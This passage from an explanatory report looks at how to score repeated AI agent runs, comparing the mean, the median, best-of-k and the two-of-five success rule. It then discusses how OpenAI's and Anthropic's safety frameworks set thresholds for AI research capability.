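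Real projects don't fit this model exactly. Retrying helps less if the agent can't do some steps at all. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being one the agent can never do, and the agent succeeds 89% of the time on the others. The average is still 80% per step, but with perfect checks and one retry per step, the project succeeds only 31% of the time. Agents can also do better than the model predicts, because they can notice their own mistakes or reach the result by a different route. Højmark and colleagues multiplied success rates for successive milestones and got estimates that were too low for this reason. The best evidence is therefore the success rate of complete projects, measured over several runs with the same checks the agent would have in practice.

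### One set of runs, several verdicts

The five example runs scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1. Suppose a developer considers an agent capable of expert-level work on this task if it scores at least 1.0, the score of the expert's solution.

| Figure compared with the bar | Value | Reaches 1.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of single runs | 0.50 | no |
| Median run | 0.40 | no |
| Best-of-3, perfect selector | 0.85 | no |
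| Best-of-4, perfect selector | 0.98 | no |
| Best-of-5, perfect selector | 1.10 | yes |
| Best-of-5, selector that recovers half the gain | 0.80 | no |
| Second-highest run | 0.50 | no |

Only one of the seven figures reaches the expert's score, and it depends entirely on one run. Still, if the task was to write a faster kernel and a second timing confirms the 1.1, the developer has a kernel that beats the expert's. It would be true to write that the agent "produced an expert-level solution in one of five runs". The claim that it "performs at expert level" would need more support, since the other four runs reached half the expert's score or less.

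The developer also has to choose which figure to report before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a company that wants to advertise its agent can report the best run, and one that wants to avoid safety requirements can report the mean.

### Requiring two successes out of five

A compromise is to require more than one success. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it solves the task in at least two independent runs, to rule out lucky one-off successes. The table shows how often agents with different true success rates would pass this rule and two others.

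| True success rate | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 99% | 94% |

The two-success rule protects well against grading errors. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, an agent that can't do the task will appear to succeed at least once in five runs 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time.

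But the rule also excludes real abilities. An agent with a 10% chance of success in each run fails the rule 92% of the time, even though a developer who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. If successes can be easily and reliably identified, leaving out this ability is a serious omission in a risk assessment. The rule also gets easier to pass with more runs, so the evaluator has to fix the number in advance. With ten runs, the same agent would have a 26% chance of at least two successes.

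If evaluators suspect a success is false, they can recheck the winning solution, which doesn't penalize agents whose successes are real but rare. They can then run the agent more times to estimate how often it succeeds. For example, if an agent succeeds in one of five runs and then fails in all 20 further runs, the new runs alone put a 95% upper confidence limit of 14% on its success rate.

### What the developers' safety frameworks require

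OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI research capability, but neither company's threshold specifies how many attempts a model gets or which statistic counts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability. A model reaches the High level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

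Under the framework's testing rules, evaluators should elicit the best performance a model can give, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, and treat the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound. These rules fit well with large budgets, and also with best-of-k if repeated runs count as part of the scaffold. But the section on measurement doesn't specify a number of attempts. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for automated tests, and the final decision rests on a holistic judgment of all the evidence.

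The two levels arguably need different statistics. A research assistant works with someone who can check its output and ask for another attempt, so a score that allows retries and accounts for the effort of checking would suit the High level. A superhuman research scientist would have to choose among its own results, so evaluators should count only the result it chooses.

The forum post on OpenAI's red line argues that the Critical level can't be measured, because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how many months "several" means. It also objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

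Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for AI research by results. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Anthropic will also consider it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. According to the policy, Anthropic can't yet say in detail which evaluations will decide whether the threshold has been met.

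If the replacement condition allows models to cost up to five times as much as people, up to 113 agent runs at \$54 each could replace one \$1,224 expert attempt. However, if models have replaced all the researchers, nobody is left to pick the best run, so oracle best-of-k would overstate how close a model is to this condition unless the models can check the results themselves. The condition on the rate of progress does not require choosing between the best run and the typical run, because actual progress already reflects failed runs and poor selection.

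The rate of progress also decided Anthropic's first positive finding. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading.

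OpenAI could define its thresholds more specifically in the next version of its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. For tasks with a numerical score, a rule could be one sentence: "The model reaches the threshold if a system that makes up to eight runs, spends up to \$1,000 in total and chooses its own final answer scores at least 1.0 on average."
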